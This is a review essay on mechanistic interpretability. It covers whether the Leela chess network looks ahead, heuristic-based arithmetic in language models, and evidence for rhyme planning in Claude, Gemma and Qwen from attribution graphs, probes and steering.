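Leela's estimated chance of winning was only about 40 percent in the problems it solved, compared with 30 percent in those it missed. A person who had found a forced checkmate would be nearly certain of winning. The estimate was no higher for short checkmates than for long ones, and Leela solved the long ones more often. When White had far fewer pieces than Black, the average estimate fell to nearly zero, even though White was winning and Leela had picked the winning move.

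The success rate on long problems is weak evidence, because composers may save their most surprising first moves for short problems. Long checkmates are also a poor test of short look-ahead, since a mate in five takes nine moves if each player's turn counts as one. The estimates for short problems are better evidence, because a mate in two takes only three moves, the same distance at which Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead. If Leela reliably worked out those three moves and used the result, it should have been confident.

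Jenner replied that the problems were probably too hard, and that Leela may have chosen many of the right first moves because they looked natural, without detecting why they won. Jenner's team had tried to exclude lucky answers by discarding puzzles that the weaker network got right. The sceptic had considered a similar filter, but worried that it would select only problems that such networks are bad at.

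By the end of this exchange, their positions were closer than their titles suggest. The sceptic accepted that Leela might combine pattern recognition with occasional look-ahead, but ruled out deliberate calculation as the source of much of its strength. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of that strength, and expected most of the network's parameters to store knowledge and patterns.

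Jenner and the sceptic still disagreed about whether look-ahead and pattern recognition are distinct. Jenner described a spectrum from a look-up table to brute-force search without any heuristics, and placed Leela far from both ends. Jenner argued that a network could learn the trick with the knight for one set of squares, then for mirror images of it, then for all rook checkmates, then for trapping a queen as well as a king, without pattern recognition suddenly becoming look-ahead at any point. The sceptic replied that even a very general pattern isn't look-ahead, because human players recognise patterns at a glance, while calculating is a different, effortful process that can find combinations they have never seen.

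### Seven moves and two lines of play

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. The seventh seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. A probe could predict that move's landing square better than chance, but not well.

Cruz sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In a puzzle labelled 112, the first two moves land on one square and the third lands on another. The labels made a large difference:

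| Puzzle type | Last three moves | Effect of patching the fifth move's square |
|---|---|---|
| 11223 | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player moves elsewhere | Strong |
| 11234 | All three land on different squares | Moderate |
| 11233 | The opponent moves, and the player captures that piece | Barely any |

The same order seemed to hold whether the three moves came first, in the middle or at the end of a line. This points to a mechanism that Leela reuses at different distances, as one would expect if it chains moves together. But the mechanism is also specialised, since L12H12 matters most in puzzles that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, matters more in puzzles that don't. Cruz says that the experiments can't settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

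Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two good lines of play, to which Leela gave roughly equal probability. Patching the third move's square in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. This shows that Leela represents more than one line, and that later moves in each line support its first move. It is weaker evidence that Leela compares the lines, because the probabilities of all the moves must add up to 1. Lowering one line's score therefore tends to raise the other's probability, even if two separate patterns produced the scores.

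*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the lines are mostly separate in a newer Leela network. Lin, Jin and colleagues replaced both the MLPs and the attention layers with sparse latents, and traced which latents supported each candidate move. Some latents have simple descriptions, such as the squares that a bishop can reach. Three chess players rated each unit's consistency from 1 to 5. The MLP latents averaged 4.15 and the original neurons 2.05, so latents look like the better unit here.

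The latents for different candidate moves formed largely parallel pathways. In one position, White could checkmate immediately with the queen, but Leela gave this move a probability of 28.8 percent and a pawn capture 35.8 percent. Lin and colleagues traced the mistake to latents that overweighted a defensive concern about one of the pawns. A procedure that generated moves and checked each for checkmate would not make this mistake.

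### Correct answers that do not survive

If a network can look ahead and still miss a simple checkmate, something else must also influence its choice. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked for this influence by switching off everything after a given layer of the original network, applying the policy output to the activations at that point, and recording which move the network would have chosen. With the last three layers switched off, the network had a rating of 1117 in their tournament, compared with 2268 for the complete network.

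In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues used nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues and found 8,648 of these *forgotten puzzles*, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They counted a puzzle as forgotten only if the network would find the player's later moves once it reached those positions.

An intermediate layer might have found the right move by chance, so the researchers repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's square was again unusually important, and the probe could identify it up to 79 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent in the solved puzzles. The researchers also examined the forgotten puzzles that showed look-ahead and in which the correct move still ranked first just before the final layer. In 29.9 percent of these, removing the one attention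 weight in L12H12 was enough to make the correct move lose first place. So look-ahead was working in these puzzles and contributed to answers that the network then discarded.

The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3 percent the network chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. To measure it, they used hand-written formulas from another chess engine, Stockfish, that score properties such as king safety. If move $m$ changes a property by $\Delta c_m$, and layer $\ell$ gives that move a probability of $\pi_\ell(m)$, the layer's preference for the property is

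$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

Early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent. Later ones increasingly favoured protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

The researchers then tried *steering*, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations. A vector that made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats, added after layer 13, recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6 to about 92 percent.

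This supports the idea that a preference for safety was overriding the correct answers, but the 71.7 percent figure probably overstates the effect. In the general set, the network with the same steering also solved 34.4 percent of the puzzles that no layer had solved. Puzzles reward sacrifices, so a network that plays more boldly will solve more of them even when none of its layers had found the answer.

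Leela's training doesn't seem to favour the safe moves. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the tree search that produces the training data on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93.1 percent of the visits on average. The preference for safety probably comes from ordinary games, where it is sensible, and fails in unusual positions.

Look-ahead in Leela therefore resembles one contribution to a sum, so it can be a real part of the network without describing the whole network well. This may also explain some of the disagreement, because Jenner and colleagues tested whether look-ahead exists in the network, while the sceptic tested whether the network as a whole behaves as if it had calculated the result.

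### Heuristics as the basic unit

Another response is to stop treating search and heuristics as alternatives. The essay *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* (2024) uses the term "Heuristics Hypothesis" for the idea that a network's computation consists of many heuristics that feed into one another. A heuristic here is a simple, local function learned from the training data, such as a logical rule, a piece of arithmetic or a look-up. One example is a rule that responds to "Michael Jordan" by adding "basketball player" to the residual stream.

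On this view, researchers should treat heuristics, not features, as the basic unit. A heuristic describes what the network does with the features it represents. The view resembles the argument that computation comes first and features are sometimes its by-product. It also makes the search for indivisible features less urgent. A heuristic that takes "red triangle" as its input would be fine as long as people understood it and the whole set of heuristics accounted for the network's behaviour.

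The hypothesis allows for search and planning, provided they are built from heuristics. The Sokoban planner, which extends its routes one square at a time, is probably the clearest example. In Leela, "a rook on this square attacks those squares" could be a heuristic, and look-ahead could be several such heuristics applied in sequence. The essay's author is unsure whether Leela has general look-ahead or specialised patterns, but thinks heuristics could describe either.

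That flexibility makes some versions of the hypothesis unfalsifiable, as the author admits, because one can break almost any computation into simple functions if there is no limit on their number. The author replies that the hypothesis also predicts that people will be able to understand the result, which could turn out to be false. But that prediction doesn't follow from the parts being simple. A computer made of billions of logic gates is very hard to understand, even though anyone can understand a single gate.

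Limits on how heuristics combine would make the hypothesis easier to test. For example, it could require each heuristic to depend on fewer than five earlier ones, or to have fewer than five different uses. Researchers could then look for networks that break the rule. The essay acknowledges that the evidence may be biased, because simple heuristics are easier to find than complicated structures.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

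The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from arithmetic, which has a clean algorithm that a language model could in principle have learned. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They focused on Llama 3 8B, which treats every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token.

Attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, and MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer there. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, are enough to produce it. Plots of each neuron's activation for different pairs of numbers show simple patterns. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits, or two equal numbers.

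None of these neurons can do the subtraction alone. The table shows how they could do it together, using three invented neurons that each add 1 to the scores of the answers they favour:

| Rule | 158 | 168 | 178 | 161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result is between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result ends in 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

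No other number scores 3, so the right answer wins, although every rule on its own also favours many wrong ones.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of the important neurons to at least one type of heuristic. When they switched off all the neurons of one type at a time, accuracy on the sums to which that heuristic applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95 percent, more than on other sums. Accuracy didn't fall to zero, partly because each sum relies on several types of heuristic. In Pythia 6.9B, they switched off the 25 best-matching neurons per layer for each individual sum, and accuracy fell almost to zero at every stage of training they tested.

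The model's mistakes also fit this account. Sums it got wrong had more matching heuristics on average than those it got right, but those heuristics gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. A proper subtraction algorithm wouldn't fail in this way.

This evidence is limited, partly because the researchers defined the types of heuristic themselves and so could find only patterns that people recognise. A model that reads numbers one digit at a time might learn something closer to the method taught in schools. The account also explains more about how the neurons' outputs combine than about how a neuron detects that a result lies between 150 and 180, which already seems to require some subtraction.

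Later work suggests the heuristics are more general. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested three Llama 3 models on the same calculations written as symbols, word problems and Python code. Many of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats, and they tended to keep the same type of heuristic. When a model solved a calculation in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run corrected most of the errors, including over 97 percent of those in addition and subtraction.

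So these neurons respond to the calculation, not just to familiar strings of symbols. The copying experiment is weaker evidence of how the model calculates, because the neurons come from layers where a probe can already read the answer. Copying them may only transfer the finished answer.

Naganna and colleagues also list rival accounts. In one, separate parallel pathways handle the answer's rough size and its exact digits. Another, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), is geometric and recalls the rotations in small networks trained on modular addition. The geometric and heuristic accounts may overlap, since a rule about remainders repeats at regular intervals, as a sine wave does. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such waves but regard them as only part of the mechanism. If they are right, "rotation" and "bag of heuristics" may partly describe the same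 neurons.

### What experiment would separate the readings

More patching of the same kind is unlikely to settle whether Leela looks ahead or recognises patterns, because both explanations predict that the squares of future moves matter. Their predictions differ for positions that combine familiar parts in ways that did not occur in training.

The sceptic proposed training a network to choose moves and to predict forced checkmates. For one type of tactic, the training data would include the right moves but no checkmate predictions. A network that looks ahead could still predict the checkmate by following its own moves to the end, while one that relies on patterns would have no basis for predicting it. Jenner objected that the result would depend on how broad the chosen type of tactic was and how much of the network the two predictions shared. If they shared nearly all of it, even a pattern-based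 network might succeed.

A variation would avoid some of this difficulty. Researchers could remove all games in which a bishop blocks a rook's checkmate, while keeping plenty in which rooks give checkmate and bishops block other checks. They could then test whether the network avoids the knight sacrifice when a bishop can block, and whether removing the weight in L12H12 changes the result. They could measure how far the network generalises by leaving out wider and wider sets of blocks, which would give Jenner's spectrum a scale even if it has no sharp boundary.

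Such experiments require training new networks, which takes a lot of compute for a strong chess player but is feasible for a small one. Changing the task takes less. In a *help mate*, the pieces move as usual, but both sides cooperate to checkmate one of the kings, so many familiar tactics are useless. The sceptic expected a network with a real look-ahead procedure to adapt quickly when retrained on these problems. Jenner also expected Leela to learn them faster than a new network would, but mostly because of knowledge closer to pattern recognition, so fast learning alone would not show whether Leela looks ahead.

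The weights could provide more direct evidence, as they did for the Sokoban planner. Leela's equivalent of the planner's plan extension kernels would be a set of weights that takes any represented move, computes what the moved piece can do next, and passes the result to the next move in the line. If the same weights did this for a rook checkmate, a trapped queen and a blocked check, "one step ahead" would be a good basic unit for Leela, but if each tactic had its own weights, the units would be the patterns.

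## Rhyming couplets: planning in a large language model

Chess has fixed rules and a definite result, so researchers know roughly what a search for a good move should look like. Most writing has neither, but a rhyming couplet comes closer. Its last word must rhyme with the end of the first line, and the words before it must lead sensibly to it. A language model, which writes one token at a time, could improvise until the end of the second line and then pick any word that rhymes, or it could choose the last word early and write towards it.

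In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line had begun. The researchers had expected the model to improvise the line without planning its rhyme.

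When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" latents at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They also suppressed the latents for both words and added one for "green" at each position in turn, which had an effect only at the line break. In 25 randomly chosen poems, they injected either "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. It did so even when the result didn't rhyme, as in "who tried to be helpful and green", which followed a line ending in "Claude". One of the published "rabbit" examples ends with "a timid hare", so those latents may represent the animal as well as the word.

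The latents also affected the middle of the line. Those for "rabbit" promoted a group of latents for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a" and helped to produce the word "like". Suppressing the "rabbit" latents removed the comparison.

Lindsey and colleagues call this planning, a word that can cover four different claims:

- The model represents a word that it will write later.
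- This representation shapes the words in between.
- The model holds several candidates for the later word at once.
- It compares the candidates by some score and chooses the best.

A model could do the first three without searching in the strict sense applied to the Sokoban network, which also requires the fourth.

### How to build an attribution graph

The couplet result began with an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how latents influence each other on the way to one output token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one like this:

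1. They train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's MLPs. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, with an average of 235 active per token.
2. They run the model on one prompt and record the active latents. They also add *error nodes*, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. With these corrections, the substitute gives exactly the model's output on that prompt.
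3. They fix the attention patterns, and the factors that rescale activations between layers, at their values for that prompt. One latent's direct effect on another's input is then linear.
4. They remove the nodes and connections that matter least to the output.

If latent $s$ has activation $a_s$ and the fixed paths from $s$ to $t$ have a combined weight of $w_{s\to t}$, the strength of the connection and the total input to $t$ are

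$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad \text{input}_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

Suppose a "rabbit" latent becomes active when its input exceeds 3. A latent for the rhyming sound has activation 4 and weight 0.6, so it contributes 2.4. A latent for "carrot" contributes 1, and an error node contributes −0.1. The total is 3.3, so the "rabbit" latent becomes active.

To decide what to remove, the researchers ignore the signs and express each connection as a share of everything entering its target. The rhyme latent's share of the input to "rabbit" is 2.4/3.5, or 69 percent. If "rabbit" in turn supplies half of the input to the output, the rhyme latent has an influence of about 34 percent through that path. With all the shares in a matrix $N$, the influence through paths of every length is

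$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I-N)^{-1} - I$$

Pruning by this measure typically removes about 90 percent of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 percent. The pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

### The "rabbit" node is a group

Researchers sort the latents in such a graph by hand into *supernodes* to make it readable. "Rabbit" in the couplet diagram is one supernode. Lindsey and colleagues hypothesise that features are a model's basic units of computation, much as cells are the basic units in biology, but their explanations mostly depend on these groups.

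Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a prompt about an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group. Three latents respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. The model is completing an acronym, so only the word's initial D matters, and the researchers treat the three latents as one node. They might have to separate the latents on another prompt.

Feature splitting makes some grouping necessary. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", but no latent was active on all twelve, and latents in larger dictionaries were even more specific. The researchers tried to automate the grouping by clustering latents with similar directions or similar connections, but no method produced all the groups they needed. They acknowledge that the grouping is somewhat subjective.

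The choice of groups affects whether the couplet graph seems to show planning. If a researcher merged the "rabbit" and "habit" latents into one node labeled "rhymes with 'grab it'", the graph would show a constraint on the ending but no competing candidates. The full graph also has latents for parts of words, such as the "ab" sound in "grab", so a finer grouping might suggest that the model assembles a sound piece by piece. The interventions support keeping "rabbit" and "habit" separate, because suppressing one made the model use the other. But the researchers usually changed whole groups at once, so the interventions do not show that every latent in a group has the same function.

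"Planning" therefore describes how the groups interact. An individual "rabbit" latent only adds up its inputs and passes on the result, much like the kernels in the Sokoban network. If Claude plans its couplets, the plan is an arrangement of smaller parts, and the size of those parts depends partly on the researcher's choices.

### Errors, attention and failed prompts

The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7 percent. Error nodes make up the difference numerically, but nobody can interpret them and the graph shows no inputs to them. For one disguised request for malicious code, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

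Fixing the attention patterns also means that the graph doesn't explain why the model attends to particular tokens. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not that an induction head found it by matching "Aunt". Similarly, in the couplet, the graph can show that information from the line break reached the last word, but not why the model attended to the line break. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a way to explain attention patterns through pairs of interacting latents and add the result to the graphs.

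Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed the relevant latents in the other half, or the model doesn't always plan. Even a successful graph covers only one prompt and does not explain the general computation in the weights.

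The interventions are better evidence than the graph because they change the original model, but some of them test less than they seem to. When attention is fixed, intervening on a direct connection in the graph will almost certainly confirm it, because the intervention uses the same linear weights. Researchers also often have to set latents to negative values, not just zero, to change the output. The rewritten lines are therefore the most convincing part of the couplet study. They show that a representation at the line break can determine both the last word and the words leading to it, at least in the poems where the experiment worked.

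### The carrot couplet in a smaller model

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the same first line to Gemma 2 2B. The model produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes just as well as Claude's line.

The test for planning has two parts. A latent must promote a specific later token, and suppressing the latent early must change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later token from the text. No latent passed both parts. The latents that promoted "habit" mattered only just before Gemma wrote it, so the model seems to have improvised, and a good rhyme is therefore not evidence of planning.

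### Is the plan in the line break or the last word?

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion with a simpler method. They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 1,050 first lines from ten rhyme families. To steer a model from "-ick" rhymes to "-ain" rhymes, they took the average activation at the end of lines of each kind and added

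$$v = 1.5\,\big(\bar h_{\text{-ain}} - \bar h_{\text{-ick}}\big)$$

to the activation at one token. In most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally produced the original one.

They call this successful forward planning, but the strength of the evidence depends on which token they steered. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. That word carries the sound to be matched, so changing its activation may have the same effect as replacing "brick" with "pain". A model that used the first line only when generating the rhyme would respond the same way without planning. Steering at the line break is more informative because the line break has no sound. It had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

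Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a similar pattern with probes and activation patching. In the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activation at the line break, and was more accurate in larger models. But when Ma and Rui replaced that activation with one from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma 3 27B seemed to rely on the line break. The other models they tested, including Llama 3 70B, used the last word of the first line.

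Maar and colleagues traced how the information travels in Gemma 2 9B. Throughout the second line, two attention heads attend to the last word of the first line and the line break, though they usually affect the output only near the end of the second line. Copying just these heads' activations from a steered run into an ordinary one reproduced 59 to 93 percent of the steering effect in four couplets. Attribution graphs with fixed attention leave out this step.

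### Does the line lead to its rhyme?

If a model chooses words to lead up to a rhyme, the earlier words in the second line should make that rhyme more likely, even without the first line. Maar and colleagues tested this by removing the first line and the final word, then having the model complete the second line. For example, "enduring every" came from a couplet that rhymed with "brick", and the original ending was "trick". In all 23 models, the new endings matched the intended rhyme family more often than expected by chance. When the researchers steered a model towards "-ain" while it wrote the line, it favoured "sun and rain", where "sun and" clearly helps to set up "rain".

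This is good evidence that information at the end of the first line shapes the words in between. It is less clear that the information is a plan for a rhyme. Words that rhyme with "night" include "light" and "bright", so an average over such lines probably carries some of their meaning as well as their sound. Steering a model towards that meaning might lead it to write about light, which would make "light" a more likely last word even if the model had not planned the rhyme.

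Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used a stricter comparison on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They defined *forward planning* as having a representation that causes a specific later word, and *backward planning* as using that representation to write a context that fits the word. At the end of the first line, they turned down the latents for the original rhyme and turned up those for another, then let the model write a new line. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of up to about 60 percent.

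They then removed the last word from both the old line and the new one, and steered the model towards the new rhyme again. If the model had written the new line to suit that rhyme, the rhyme should have been easier to produce after the new line than after the old one. But steering worked equally well with either line. The model's internal circuit also suggested that it retrieved the rhyming sound late. Near the end of the second line, latents for "near the end of a line" became active and made the model attend back to the first line for that sound.

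Both studies include Qwen3 models, so the choice of models cannot fully explain their disagreement. The tests also differ in sensitivity. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering, so the model had strong information about the rhyme whatever the second line contained. Maar and colleagues removed that information, so their test could detect a slight influence from the remaining words. Small models may therefore shape their lines a little towards a rhyme, but there is no strong evidence that they usually build the whole line around it, as Claude did with "rabbit".

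### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

Planning is easier to detect over shorter distances. Hanna and Ameisen wrote prompts in which a small word depends on a later one:

| Prompt | Next word | Later word |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant |
| There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 |
| El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el | pulpo (octopus) |

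To choose correctly between "a" and "an", a model needs information about the word that follows. All five Qwen3 models usually chose "a" when it was correct, but "a" is the more common article, and the two smallest models always chose it. Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" when it was needed.

Latents for words such as "accountant" were active before the article. Setting them to zero made "an" less likely in cases the models had got right. Multiplying them by five helped in cases the models had got wrong, including in the middle-sized models. Neither change had much effect when the answer was "a", which a model can output by default.

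Hanna and Ameisen tested whether an "accountant" latent affects the article only because it happens to point in a similar direction to the output for "an". They repeated the interventions with all other latents frozen, so that only the direct effect remained. The effects were much weaker, which suggests that "accountant" works partly through other latents that affect which article the model outputs. This supports the claims that the model represents a later word and that the later word shapes an earlier one. The later word is only one word ahead, though, and the researchers had less success with the Spanish prompts.

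Maar and colleagues found the same effect when models answered questions. Steering from "eye" towards "heart" at the question mark made all 23 models use "a" more and "an" less. In Gemma 2 9B, the heads that carried rhymes contributed little to question answering, and a different head seemed important. Hanna and Ameisen also think that models learn separate planning mechanisms for separate tasks. If so, "planning" refers to a kind of mechanism rather than a single component that a model reuses for every task.

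Ordinary training may put little pressure on models to plan. At every step, the model receives the correct text so far, even if its own prediction was wrong. If it predicts "a" instead of "an", it is penalized for that one mistake and then continues from "an". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training a model on its own outputs could create more pressure to plan, because the model then has to continue from its earlier choices. The open models in these studies are also fairly small, so weak planning in them is poor evidence about much larger systems.

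### Plans in computer code

Nainani and colleagues also applied their test to 60 short programming tasks that the chat version of Gemma 2 2B could solve. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the other 36 without either label. Some cases were ambiguous because the later token already appeared in the prompt, or because suppressing a latent turned the output into nonsense.

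In one task, the model had to write Python code to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which Python numbers as item 1. Before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule, latents promoting the later "1" were already active. When the researchers suppressed these latents, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma and never wrote the rule.

In a less convincing case, the task was to compute the $n$-th tetrahedral number, $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. The researchers traced the plan for the "2" back to a first-layer latent at the word "find" in the task description, about 160 tokens before the formula. It seems unlikely that the model had worked out the formula by then. Suppressing that latent may have disrupted the model's processing of the task in some other way, which would also satisfy the test.

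The base model, without chat training, solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. On the tetrahedral task, it had latents promoting both the correct "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus sign made the model write the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that chat training helps a model choose between plans it could already form.

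### Candidates without a known score

The competing tokens in Gemma, and "rabbit" and "habit" in Claude, support the claim that a model can hold several candidates at once. This alone is not very surprising, since a model that predicts text has to represent several possibilities whenever it is unsure what comes next. The interventions are important because they show that the candidates help cause the later text and don't just forecast it.

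None of these studies identifies a score by which a model compares its candidates. The strength of each candidate's latents could serve as this score, since path strength did so in the Sokoban network, where a path weakened when it met an obstacle. Nobody has shown that the latents for "rabbit" weaken in the same way when a good line ending in "rabbit" would be hard to write. They may be strong only because "rabbit" rhymes with "grab it" and is associated with carrots.

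The "green" experiment gives a weak reason to doubt that Claude checks its choice later. If Claude kept scoring endings for rhyme, it should often have rejected "green", yet it usually wrote towards whichever word the researchers injected. But the injection may have had the same effect as the result of a finished comparison, or may have been strong enough to override one.

An instruction such as "do not mention animals" could help distinguish these possibilities. If "rabbit" became active in the early layers and then faded as "habit" grew, the model would seem to be generating a candidate and rejecting it. Researchers could then look for what made "rabbit" fade and test whether changing it made "rabbit" active again. If "rabbit" never became active, the instruction would have narrowed the options before the model had any to compare.
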